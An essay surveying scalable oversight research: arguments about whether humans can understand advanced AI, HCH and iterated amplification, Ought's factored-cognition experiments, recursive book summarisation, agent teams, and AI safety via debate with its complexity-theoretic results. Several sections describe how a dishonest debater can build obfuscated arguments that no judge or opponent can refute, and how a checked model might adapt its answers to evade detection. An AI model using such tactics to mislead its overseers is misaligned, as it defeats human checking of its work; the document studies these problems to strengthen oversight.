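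A companion page, *Strong uncontainability*, gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how to cool a house. She might suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but she wouldn't suggest an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, she wouldn't expect the machine to cool anything until someone told her how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can power a compressor.

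She can understand the blueprint in principle, because she has the same kind of brain as we do and could learn the physics with perhaps a few years of schooling. Her case is therefore not cognitive closure, although it looks like it. But she can't understand the blueprint this afternoon, and if someone asked her now whether the machine was safe to build, she might see only a metal box with pipes and find nothing to object to.

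*Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence could have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. It sets aside the "trivial sense" in which people could follow rules on paper to simulate a mind that did understand. Those people would be like the person in Searle's Chinese room, carrying out the steps of someone else's understanding.

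### Complete explanations of AI decisions

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will not be able to understand some of what advanced AI does. He uses *incomprehensibility* to mean that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. His example is a neural network that approves mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. But one that includes all hundred and the network's weights is no more useful than a copy of the network.

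He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits, but only half as many strings of N − 1, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He infers that some decisions have no accurate explanation shorter than the model and data that produced them. But the argument limits only how short an explanation can be, and someone with unlimited time doesn't need a short one. Overseers also rarely need an explanation this complete. If a regulator wants to know whether an applicant's stated age changed the decision, she can run the system twice, changing only the age.

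Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, some true statements can't be proved from it. He treats decisions as conjectures and explanations as proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But an AI system reaches a decision through a finite computation, and a record of the steps proves that the program produced that output. There may be no proof that the decision was *correct*, but in that case an AI reasoning from the same axioms couldn't prove it either.

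Deutsch discusses a related case with Patel. He says that even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, people could write it down and understand its properties, though they couldn't always calculate its value. Understanding the law without being able to make every prediction from it may be enough for a physicist, but an overseer often needs the prediction.

Yampolskiy also predicts a barrier at any concept that would take an IQ above 250 to understand, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score measures how a person compares with other people, not how hard a concept is. More practically, he argues that limited memory and attention could keep people from understanding even fairly easy concepts. He says people will fail "in practice" to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations because people and superintelligences aren't in the same class of machine,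 "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are". He therefore agrees with Deutsch about what people could compute with unlimited time.

### What either answer would mean for safety

If Deutsch is right, a person could eventually understand any AI system, but it doesn't follow that they could do so in an hour or a year.

Even if McGinn is right that people could never explain consciousness, however long they had, they may still be able to understand the facts that safety depends on. His argument relies on a peculiar feature of consciousness, that we know it by introspection and can't observe it by looking at a brain. By contrast, engineers already have the concepts they need to ask whether a program will send users' passwords to an outside server, though the question may be very hard to answer. To use McGinn's argument against human oversight, someone would have to identify a fact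 that safety depends on, say what concept people would need to grasp it, and explain why they can't form that concept.

Such facts could exist, for instance if an AI system based its plans on physics that no human could learn. Even then, people might be able to rule out some outcomes without understanding the plan. *Strong uncontainability* says that we know the rules of chemistry well enough to believe that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold using non-radioactive chemicals. Similarly, McGinn's Humean mind could never explain why a heated gas tank bursts but could learn from experience to keep tanks away from fires.

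## Can many short stretches of human thought replace one long one?

People can divide up the reading of a long explanation. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that they also divide up the thinking, into much smaller parts. These researchers hope people can break a question that would take someone years into parts that each take a few minutes and require little knowledge of the rest. If this works, people with only minutes each could oversee work that none of them could evaluate alone.

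### A person who consults copies of himself

Paul Christiano described an idealised version of this in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this process *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

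A commenter asked how the process ever produces an answer, since if Hugh just passes each question on, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. Another commenter replied that it works if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the rest. To prove a theorem, he might find three smaller results that would be enough to prove it, and ask a copy to prove each. Those copies might split their results again, until the pieces are simple enough to prove directly. Each copy then returns its proof to whoever asked for it. Copies in different branches don't talk to each other, so they may prove the same small result thousands of times.

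This definition doesn't specify how long Hugh thinks. One commenter noted that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the human h and the time t that each copy gets. Another asked Christiano what a version with ten levels could do if each person got one day of thinking and ten questions. Christiano guessed that it was "in the ballpark" of being able to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other references to longer texts. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter objected that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

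That tree contains about 1.1 billion people, so although each of them thinks for only a day, together they think for three million years.

### Training a model to imitate the tree

*Iterated amplification* is a training method meant to approximate such a tree without employing a billion people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* as a loop:

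1. A person, H, takes a question and splits it into subquestions. Copies of the current model, X, answer these, and H combines their answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.
3. The second model and copies of X work through many more questions together.
4. X trains on the results, learning to produce in one go the answers that had taken a team. The loop then repeats with the improved X.

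At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions easy enough to manage alone. Once X has learned to answer those, H can answer questions that split into easy ones, and X learns those next. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree that X imitates. A tree in which everyone asks two questions has over a billion people by the thirtieth level, but X could learn to imitate it in about 30 rounds if it learned perfectly each time.

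Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and X must work out where an item ends up after many moves. To find where it is after 40 moves, H can ask where it is after 20, and then where another 20 moves lead from there. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of H splitting a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

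But H in these experiments was a hand-written program. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks. They expect humans can, partly because the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do even slightly better than one, X can learn from the difference. Someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system, for example, could split the question into usefulness, cost and risks, then split each of those again.

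Even if this works, the finished model doesn't contain the tree. Christiano and colleagues note that X may solve a task in a totally different way from how H split it. A person who could follow every step of the tree might still be unable to follow what X does.

### What amplification can reach in theory

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that amplification reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. In the proof, Hugh receives a snapshot of such a computer's memory. He works out what the computer would do in one step, then passes the new snapshot to a copy of himself, who works out the next step. The copy who sees the computer halt reports the answer, and the others pass it back up the chain. Each person's work takes polynomial time because the snapshot is short.

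But the chain can be extremely long. Counting through every 40-digit binary number takes about 1.1 trillion steps, or about two million years at a minute per step. The proof leaves out this time because each consultation is an oracle query, which counts as one step.

Training can shorten the chain with the same trick as in the 64-item task. Hugh asks one copy what the memory will look like halfway through, then gives that snapshot to another copy and asks what the memory will look like at the end. The tree is then only about 40 levels deep, so 40 rounds of training might be enough. But X must now learn to predict the result of half a trillion steps at once, and complexity theorists generally believe that no efficient machine could do this for every such problem.

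Hubinger's proofs avoid this difficulty by assuming that models can be arbitrarily strong and that training finds the optimal one. A commenter pointed out that if the optimal model would solve problems that no machine we can build could, then we can't build the optimal model, and arguments about its safety don't establish the safety of whatever we build instead. Another commenter replied that results about optimal models are still useful, just as he trusts a learning algorithm more if it provably reaches the best solution given unlimited data and computing power. That may be a good reason to prefer one training method to another, but it gives little reason to believe a particular answer.

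The proofs also assume that the human reliably solves every problem in P. A person who made one mistake in every 10,000 steps would, on average, invalidate the chain within a week.

Hubinger later showed that amplification reaches EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponentially many steps. The computer's memory may be too large for anyone to read, so the copies ask about one part at a time. To find out what the computer does at step i, Hugh asks what state it was in at step i − 1 and which symbols were near where it was working. He can do this even when i is in the trillions, since a number that size takes only a line to write. If the copies can also exchange pointers (references to texts of any length), amplification reaches every problem a computer can solve at all.

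This means that the answer will be correct if the model is optimal. Hubinger says explicitly that it doesn't mean the human could verify the answer. Someone who knows that the model is optimal can trust the answer without understanding or checking it, but she needs some other way of finding out that the model is optimal.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that people can solve complex problems by splitting them into pieces, each of which someone can solve without knowing about the rest. Ought, a research non-profit, tested this with human volunteers.

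In an experiment called Relay, which ran from September to November 2018, 103 programmers worked on 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone new to the puzzle. They put in 48 hours of work and solved four puzzles. A player working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

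That averages 72 minutes of work per puzzle, and a good programmer working alone might have solved many of the puzzles in that time. But the players didn't spread their turns evenly, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. The longest chain had 41 people, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress but never found a one-line bug, which is probably why they didn't solve the puzzle. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the puzzle and a large program in ten minutes. On another puzzle, the players' answer was off by only a hundred-millionth.

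One player recalled sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading the problem and what others had tried. The player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, because that step didn't require understanding the whole puzzle.

Suppose each player spends eight of the ten minutes reading the notes and two working on the puzzle. Five players would then spend fifty minutes to do ten minutes of work. A puzzle that needs an hour of work would take 30 players and five hours in total. If the turns were twice as long, each player could work for twelve minutes, so five players could finish in an hour and forty minutes. But if the notes grew until they took ten minutes to read, adding more ten-minute players wouldn't help, because none of them would have time left to work.

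Ought gave several reasons not to generalise from Relay. Players tended to need several attempts to learn to leave their work in good order for the next person instead of rushing ahead. Some might not have been able to solve the puzzles even alone, and strangers couldn't be confident in each other's code. Nobody rigorously compared the results with those of people working alone, either. These are good reasons to think a practised team would do better. Relay is also only a loose test of HCH, because players passed the whole problem down a line and nobody had to split it.

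### Reading and judging in pieces

Ought's other early experiments were closer to HCH. Participants split questions into trees of smaller questions, and each person saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. The original questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, roughly twelve times as long. Ought was confident that participants could learn to answer them reliably with more practice and time. It also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters they could read and write.

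A twelvefold overhead might not matter for iterated amplification, where the model eventually does nearly all the work, but it would matter a great deal to a team of human reviewers with a deadline.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other participants judged single steps without seeing the review or the other steps. The claim passed only if every step passed.

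With the best settings, chosen after seeing the data, 10 of 24 true claims passed and only 1 of 25 false ones did, so the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. But people rated the same step very differently, and the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their ratings. When Ought used the median rating and required at least 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

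Some of the mistakes came from splitting the argument. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant this as a comment on their maturity. The full review made it fairly clear that they were older, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation proved it. With more time, a judge might have been more cautious, but she couldn't have learned the characters' ages from the quotations.

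### Summarising novels

OpenAI tried splitting on a larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). The researchers trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could take in only about 1,500 words at once. They cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to a summary of the book. Human trainers wrote or compared summaries of single pieces.

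These people took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and another hour to write a summary. They took about two and a half minutes to read a single passage, then four minutes to write a summary or a minute and a half to compare two summaries. Each judgement was therefore more than 50 times faster than one that required reading the book.

Most of this saving came from having the model do the other pieces. If people had summarised all 200 passages at six and a half minutes each, they would have spent nearly 22 hours before combining the summaries, while one person could have read and summarised the whole book in 13 hours.

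On average, the best model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, though just over 5% scored six out of seven, a score that human summaries sometimes got. Many read like lists of events. Errors in the lower summaries carried upward, and the people judging the higher levels couldn't catch them because they compared each summary only with the ones below it. The model reported a marriage proposal in a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* where a character is asked for her hand for a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss clues in mysteries that matter only later, and love or resentment that builds through details too small to mention in any chapter's summary.

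The short judgements were enough to train the model. To measure how good its summaries were, though, Wu and colleagues still had two people read each of 40 new books in full, which took each reader 12 hours per book.

Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs to split one up for them any more. But a person checking a summary of the novel still has to choose between reading the book and relying on summaries of its parts.

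### Which tasks split well

The most impressive success so far is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call to a language model. They sampled answers for each move until one was several votes ahead of any other, and the completed run had no mistakes.

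Voting greatly reduces errors under these conditions. Suppose the model gets each move right 99% of the time and has only one wrong answer to choose from. Without voting, it would typically fail after about a hundred moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the errors to about one in a million moves, and a lead of four cuts them to about one in a hundred million.

But voting helps only if the right answer is the most popular one. Ought's judges tended to believe whatever claim they saw, even when it was false, so asking more people like them would have made the wrong verdict more certain. The Towers of Hanoi also has a simple rule for each move, and the positions of the disks contain all the information about earlier moves that is needed for the next one. Meyerson and colleagues themselves divided the task into steps, and they describe finding good divisions automatically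 as an open question.

Teams of AI agents provide evidence on less tidy tasks. The evidence bears only indirectly on people, because agents read much faster, but agents, like people, have to pass on what they know in messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents that had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, the best kind of team scored 63% on average, compared with 35% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, though only the third was necessary.

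Overlapping pieces of a task cause trouble even when agents can talk freely. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program. The features were compatible but often touched the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that did both features. The paired agents ignored questions, failed to do what they had agreed to do, and misjudged what their partners were doing.

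Those models are now about a year old, and stronger ones seem to work together better. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (October 2026), agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour without seeing its code. Teams of strong agents did better than a single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer.

Splitting the work more finely doesn't reliably help either. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested models that handle a long text by calling themselves on parts of it, and found that deeper levels of calls led to redundant work and long delays. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) cites a more promising approach, which divides a program based on the dependencies between its parts.

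This requires knowing the dependencies in advance. A tool can list which files in a program use which others, but a reviewer looking for hidden harm may not know which parts interact, as with the three software changes that together let anyone log in without a password.

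## What can the judge of a debate decide in a fixed amount of time?

A reviewer who doesn't know which parts of a large piece of work to check could get help from someone who does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that a second AI system provide this help by arguing against the first in front of a human judge. If debate works, the judge has to understand only the point that the two systems end up disputing, which might take her a few minutes even when understanding the whole argument would take years.

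### One path through the argument

In the basic game, two AI debaters each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only whether two weeks is soon enough, without hearing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. She reads only one debate, though there would be ten billion possible debates of ten statements if every statement had ten sensible replies.

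A single debate can be enough for the judge to decide if strong opponents choose which arguments it follows. A novice at the board game Go can't evaluate a professional's move, but can watch two professionals finish the game and then count the score. The proposal depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

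### Counting primes by halving

To see how much a debate could settle in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the two debaters, Alice and Bob, unlimited computing power. On its own, the judge can answer questions in P. If Alice can give it a solution to check, it can answer questions in NP. If Bob can then reply, it can answer questions of the form "is there something Alice can say such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge sides with Alice?" Each further round adds another "there is" or "whatever". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. The result reaches PSPACE because a debate is a two-player game of limited length, and PSPACE covers such games.

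Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob points to the false half, and Alice divides that count into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to 13 to 16. Alice says there is one prime in 13 and 14 and another in 15 and 16. Bob points to the last pair, and Alice has to say which of the two is prime. The judge can see that either answer is wrong, since 15 is 3 × 5 and 16 is even.

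If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too, so Bob can always find a wrong half to point to. There are no wrong halves for him to find if Alice is honest throughout.

Doubling the range adds one round. For the numbers up to 2^40, the judge needs 40 rounds, which take 40 minutes at a minute a round, while checking every number would take two million years. For the numbers up to 2^2048, she needs 2,048 rounds, or 34 hours of adding and subtracting numbers hundreds of digits long. Both are fast by the theorem's standard, but most people would not consider 34 hours of arithmetic quick.

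Bob's work grows much faster than the judge's. To know which half is wrong, he has to count the primes himself, and the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the range. That is about a million for 2^40, but a 309-digit number for 2^2048. No real debater could do this, so an honest Bob wouldn't know which half to point to. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

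### Errors that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this problem also comes up in much more ordinary debates. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest one couldn't locate. In such an *obfuscated argument*, each step looks sound, and both debaters know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong.

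They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. Bob can run a quick test that proves it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then argues in two steps that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, choosing X so that both steps look equally plausible. Bob knows at least one step is false but can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could find the factors by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges, but no known algorithm can efficiently factor numbers like this one. If Alice keeps splitting each range in two, there are about a million ranges after twenty rounds, and at most two contain a factor. Bob has to guess which ranges to challenge, so the judge will almost certainly end up checking one that Alice is right about.

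Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat a debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that factors are so hard to find that failing to find one is weak evidence that none exist. But they also give a method that works for other claims. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and that A implies F. One of these must be false, since together they would make F true. She then defends each of them by splitting it in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. Checking them all at a minute each would take 17 hours, and a judge who checks only one has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

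The judge can't reject every long argument that would fail if one step were wrong, because honest arguments can look the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics answers, they had about thirty steps with less than half the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. A dishonest opponent can always say that the argument contains a mistake he can't find, which is also what an honest Bob says about RSA-2048.

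They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that can be verified with that much power. For polynomial-time debaters, the relevant class is MA instead of PSPACE. MA is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the solution may make random choices and needs to be right only with high probability.

This is a large concession. A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's unsupported sentences. Barnes replied that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. She and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step.

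### Writing the whole argument down

If an argument is short enough, the judge needs very little time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the judge needs to check only one step. One debater, Alice, writes out every step she took to reach her answer. Wherever the task calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. The other debater, Bob, reads all of it and names one step that he thinks is wrong, which the judge then checks. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice can't hide an error from Bob, because a person could judge every step, so Bob can check each one by predicting that person's verdict.

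This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the more realistic case in which answers vary. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. She predicts that 75% of people would agree that the flaw is clear. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

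The number of raters doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be far too large to be practical. It grows with the square of K, which measures how much the conclusion's probability can shift when the probabilities of people's answers shift. With K = 1, the conclusion shifts no more than the answers do. Even then, the published protocol requires measuring an opinion to within a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million ratings. At a minute each, settling one disputed step would take more than 160 working years, and the guarantee is that the debate comes out right at least 60% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues probably chose these constants to make the proof simple, and anyone using the method would accept a rougher poll.

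The debaters also have to write the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, explains why this may be impossible in practice. During training, a model may have learned a shortcut that answers a question almost immediately, while a version of the reasoning that people could follow might be about as long as all the data the model learned from.

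Alice could save effort by using her shortcuts and spelling out only the step that Bob disputes, but then Bob has to know which step to dispute, and obfuscated arguments become possible again. The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. He could multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she wrongly says no, he can prove it, because he knows the factors. This seems to work for factoring, but for some other problems Bob can't produce a convincing test question with a known answer.

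### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

More recent methods let Alice use shortcuts but restrict the kind of argument she can make. One of these, *prover-estimator debate*, dates from 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version, because the main theorem in an earlier draft contained an error. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but instead of having to find the false one, Bob gives a probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked, and a person judges the last one.

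Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Any subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. Under the old rules Bob lost if he couldn't find the error, but now Alice loses if she can't find a mistake in his probabilities.

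But Bob can defeat some correct arguments in the same way. If a true claim depends on 100 subclaims all being true, a little doubt about each adds up to a lot of doubt about the claim. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

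Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. Seventeen of the 66 would have to be wrong to change the result. If a random 17 of them were wrong, each supporting paper would have a 26% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly be wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, a single error would change the result, and ρ would be 50. If the claim needed all 99 papers to be right, ρ would be 99.

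When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. This is the safer way to fail, but it may happen often. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, the UK government's AI Security Institute expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret a vague question before gathering evidence on it, and a wrong interpretation would make all the evidence irrelevant.

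Prover-estimator debate also requires a lot of computation from Bob. His probabilities have to cover every combination of true and false subclaims, and for 99 papers there are 2^99 combinations, about 6 × 10^29. The method is therefore practical only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts. UK AISI thinks this exponential growth in computation is probably unavoidable in the current proof. The theorem guarantees only that Bob can compete with Alice on average over many questions, using a strategy that may depend on hers.

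Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a method in October 2026 that removes several of these weaknesses:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the subclaims could change the conclusion. If the result is above an agreed limit, ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
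4. After d rounds, a person judges the subclaim they have reached.

The quantity in the second step is *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing all their truth values would change the conclusion. Bob gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more, keeping the total as small as he can while making the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. That total is the fractional block sensitivity. With 66 of 99 papers in support, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the supporting papers, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The total is about 4, the same number as before.

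Bob also uses the weights to choose a subclaim, picking each one with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she is wrong about form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, even if he has no idea which ones are false. The same is true in every round, so the probability of catching a false claim in a single debate is at least 1/ρ^d. This bound holds for each individual question, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

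### Twenty bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) introduced *debate query complexity*, which measures the judge's work more directly. Two debaters with unlimited computing power argue over a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, writing a transcript of any length. The judge reads bits of the input or the transcript one at a time, choosing each based on what she has read so far. The question's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits she must be able to read for the honest debater to be sure of winning.

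They prove that this number is small for any question that a circuit of reasonable size can answer. A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Suppose Alice says the answer is no and writes down the output of every gate. If the true answer is yes, then either her list ends in a yes or at least one gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, because a list with every gate right would end in the right answer. Bob writes down the number of such a gate. The judge reads that number, then Alice's output for the gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they match. If Alice was honest, every gate matches and Bob has no error to point to.

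In a circuit with s gates, a gate's number takes log₂(s) bits to write. The judge reads that number and three more bits to check the gate, for a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits. This comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates and only 63 for one with 10^18.

The same trick shortens other debates. In the original theorem, the judge runs a polynomial-time algorithm on the transcript. That algorithm can be written as a circuit, so Alice can write out what the judge would have computed, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that judges who read on the order of log n bits can decide exactly the problems in *PSPACE/poly*. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed set of notes, at most polynomially long, for each input length.

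They conclude that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 (log₂ of a million) is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input, because a judge who reads 20 bits, each time choosing between two places to look next, can reach only about a million places. The upper limit depends on the size of the circuit. It is 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates, and may be several times 20 for harder problems. These numbers are still small, so the exact figure matters less than what a query is.

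A query is one bit. Computers usually store a letter of English as eight bits, so 23 bits is slightly less than three letters. Twenty of those bits give the location Bob points to, and the other three are all the evidence. The judge can decide on so little because her last task is to confirm something like "1 AND 0 is 0". Deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw is one human judgement, but it isn't one query. To turn it into queries, someone would have to write human judgement as a circuit that both debaters and the judge know.

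The count also leaves out the debaters' work. Alice may have to write out the entire computation, which for a circuit with 10^18 gates would take her 32 years at a billion gates a second. The judge would then read 63 bits. If a circuit has only a million gates, an ordinary computer can check them all in well under a second, so nobody needs a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions that need human judgement as open problems.

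### A million judgements

Li and colleagues deal with both of these, and reach a much larger number. They treat human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask. They count each question to the person as a query, and give the judge an honest Bob as a helper. Suppose an argument has d levels, each with a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the claims at the bottom are different. The judge and helper then need at least 0.8 × ρ^d queries between them to be right 90% of the time. No set of rules can avoid this, so Li and colleagues' method is about as good as possible under these assumptions.

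In an argument with ten levels, where ρ is 4 and every claim rests on 99 others, checking one claim takes about 4^10 (1,048,576) judgements. At a minute each, that is about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine working years. Judging all 99^10 claims at the bottom instead, about 9 × 10^19, would take 170 trillion years. The method is much less work, but it still takes far more time than anyone would spend. A million debates would also catch a false claim only about 63% of the time in the worst case, and raising that to 95% would take three million.

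The depth of an argument affects the time needed to judge it more than anything else does. The table shows how long ρ^d judgements take at a minute each, for arguments in which every claim rests on 99 subclaims and needs a majority of them to be true.

| Levels | All 99 subclaims in support (ρ ≈ 2) | 66 of 99 in support (ρ ≈ 4) | Judging every claim at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 minutes | 1 hour | 16,000 hours |
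| 5 | 32 minutes | 17 hours | 160 million hours |
| 10 | 17 hours | 17,500 hours | 1.5 × 10^18 hours |

Twenty bits and a million judgements can both be right because they assume different things about Bob. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Bob is all-powerful and already knows where the error is, so the judge only has to read the part he points to. In Li and colleagues' proof, Bob can't know whether a claim at the bottom is false until a person has judged it. Finding the error takes most of the million queries, and the judge needs only one to confirm it.

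Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that doubly-efficient debate would cut the human judgements needed for the same argument to one. But the debaters would have to work through all 99^10 claims, which would take about 2,900 years at a billion claims a second.

Between these extremes, a Bob who can predict people's judgements could do most of the searching himself. He could run the million random debates against copies of Alice, predict the verdict each time, and bring the judge only the claims on which he expects her to disagree with Alice. If his predictions were perfect, the judge might have to judge only one claim. If he were wrong about one claim in a thousand, he would bring her about a thousand false alarms along with the real error, and she would need about 17 hours. This estimate assumes that his mistakes are random. If Alice could learn which judgements Bob gets wrong, she could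 choose false claims that he would miss, and more samples wouldn't help him find them. The search would take 17,500 hours if people had to do all of it, and how much of it an AI can do for them depends on how well it predicts their judgements.

### Rewinding a single model

All of these debates need one debater to argue for the truth and to be about as capable as the other. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that this may be unrealistic and look for ways to check a single AI system that might be lying. Nobody can do this efficiently for every task. If a conclusion depends on every one of a million human judgements being right, the judge has to check all million. But suppose the conclusion would stay the same even if up to a fraction ε of the judgements were wrong. Then the conclusion can be false only if more than that fraction are wrong, and a random sample of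 a few times 1/ε judgements will probably include a wrong one.

The model might still adapt its answers to the questions it has already been asked. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent this by saving the model's state and restoring it before each new question. The restored model has no record of the checker's earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers along the way to keep them consistent.

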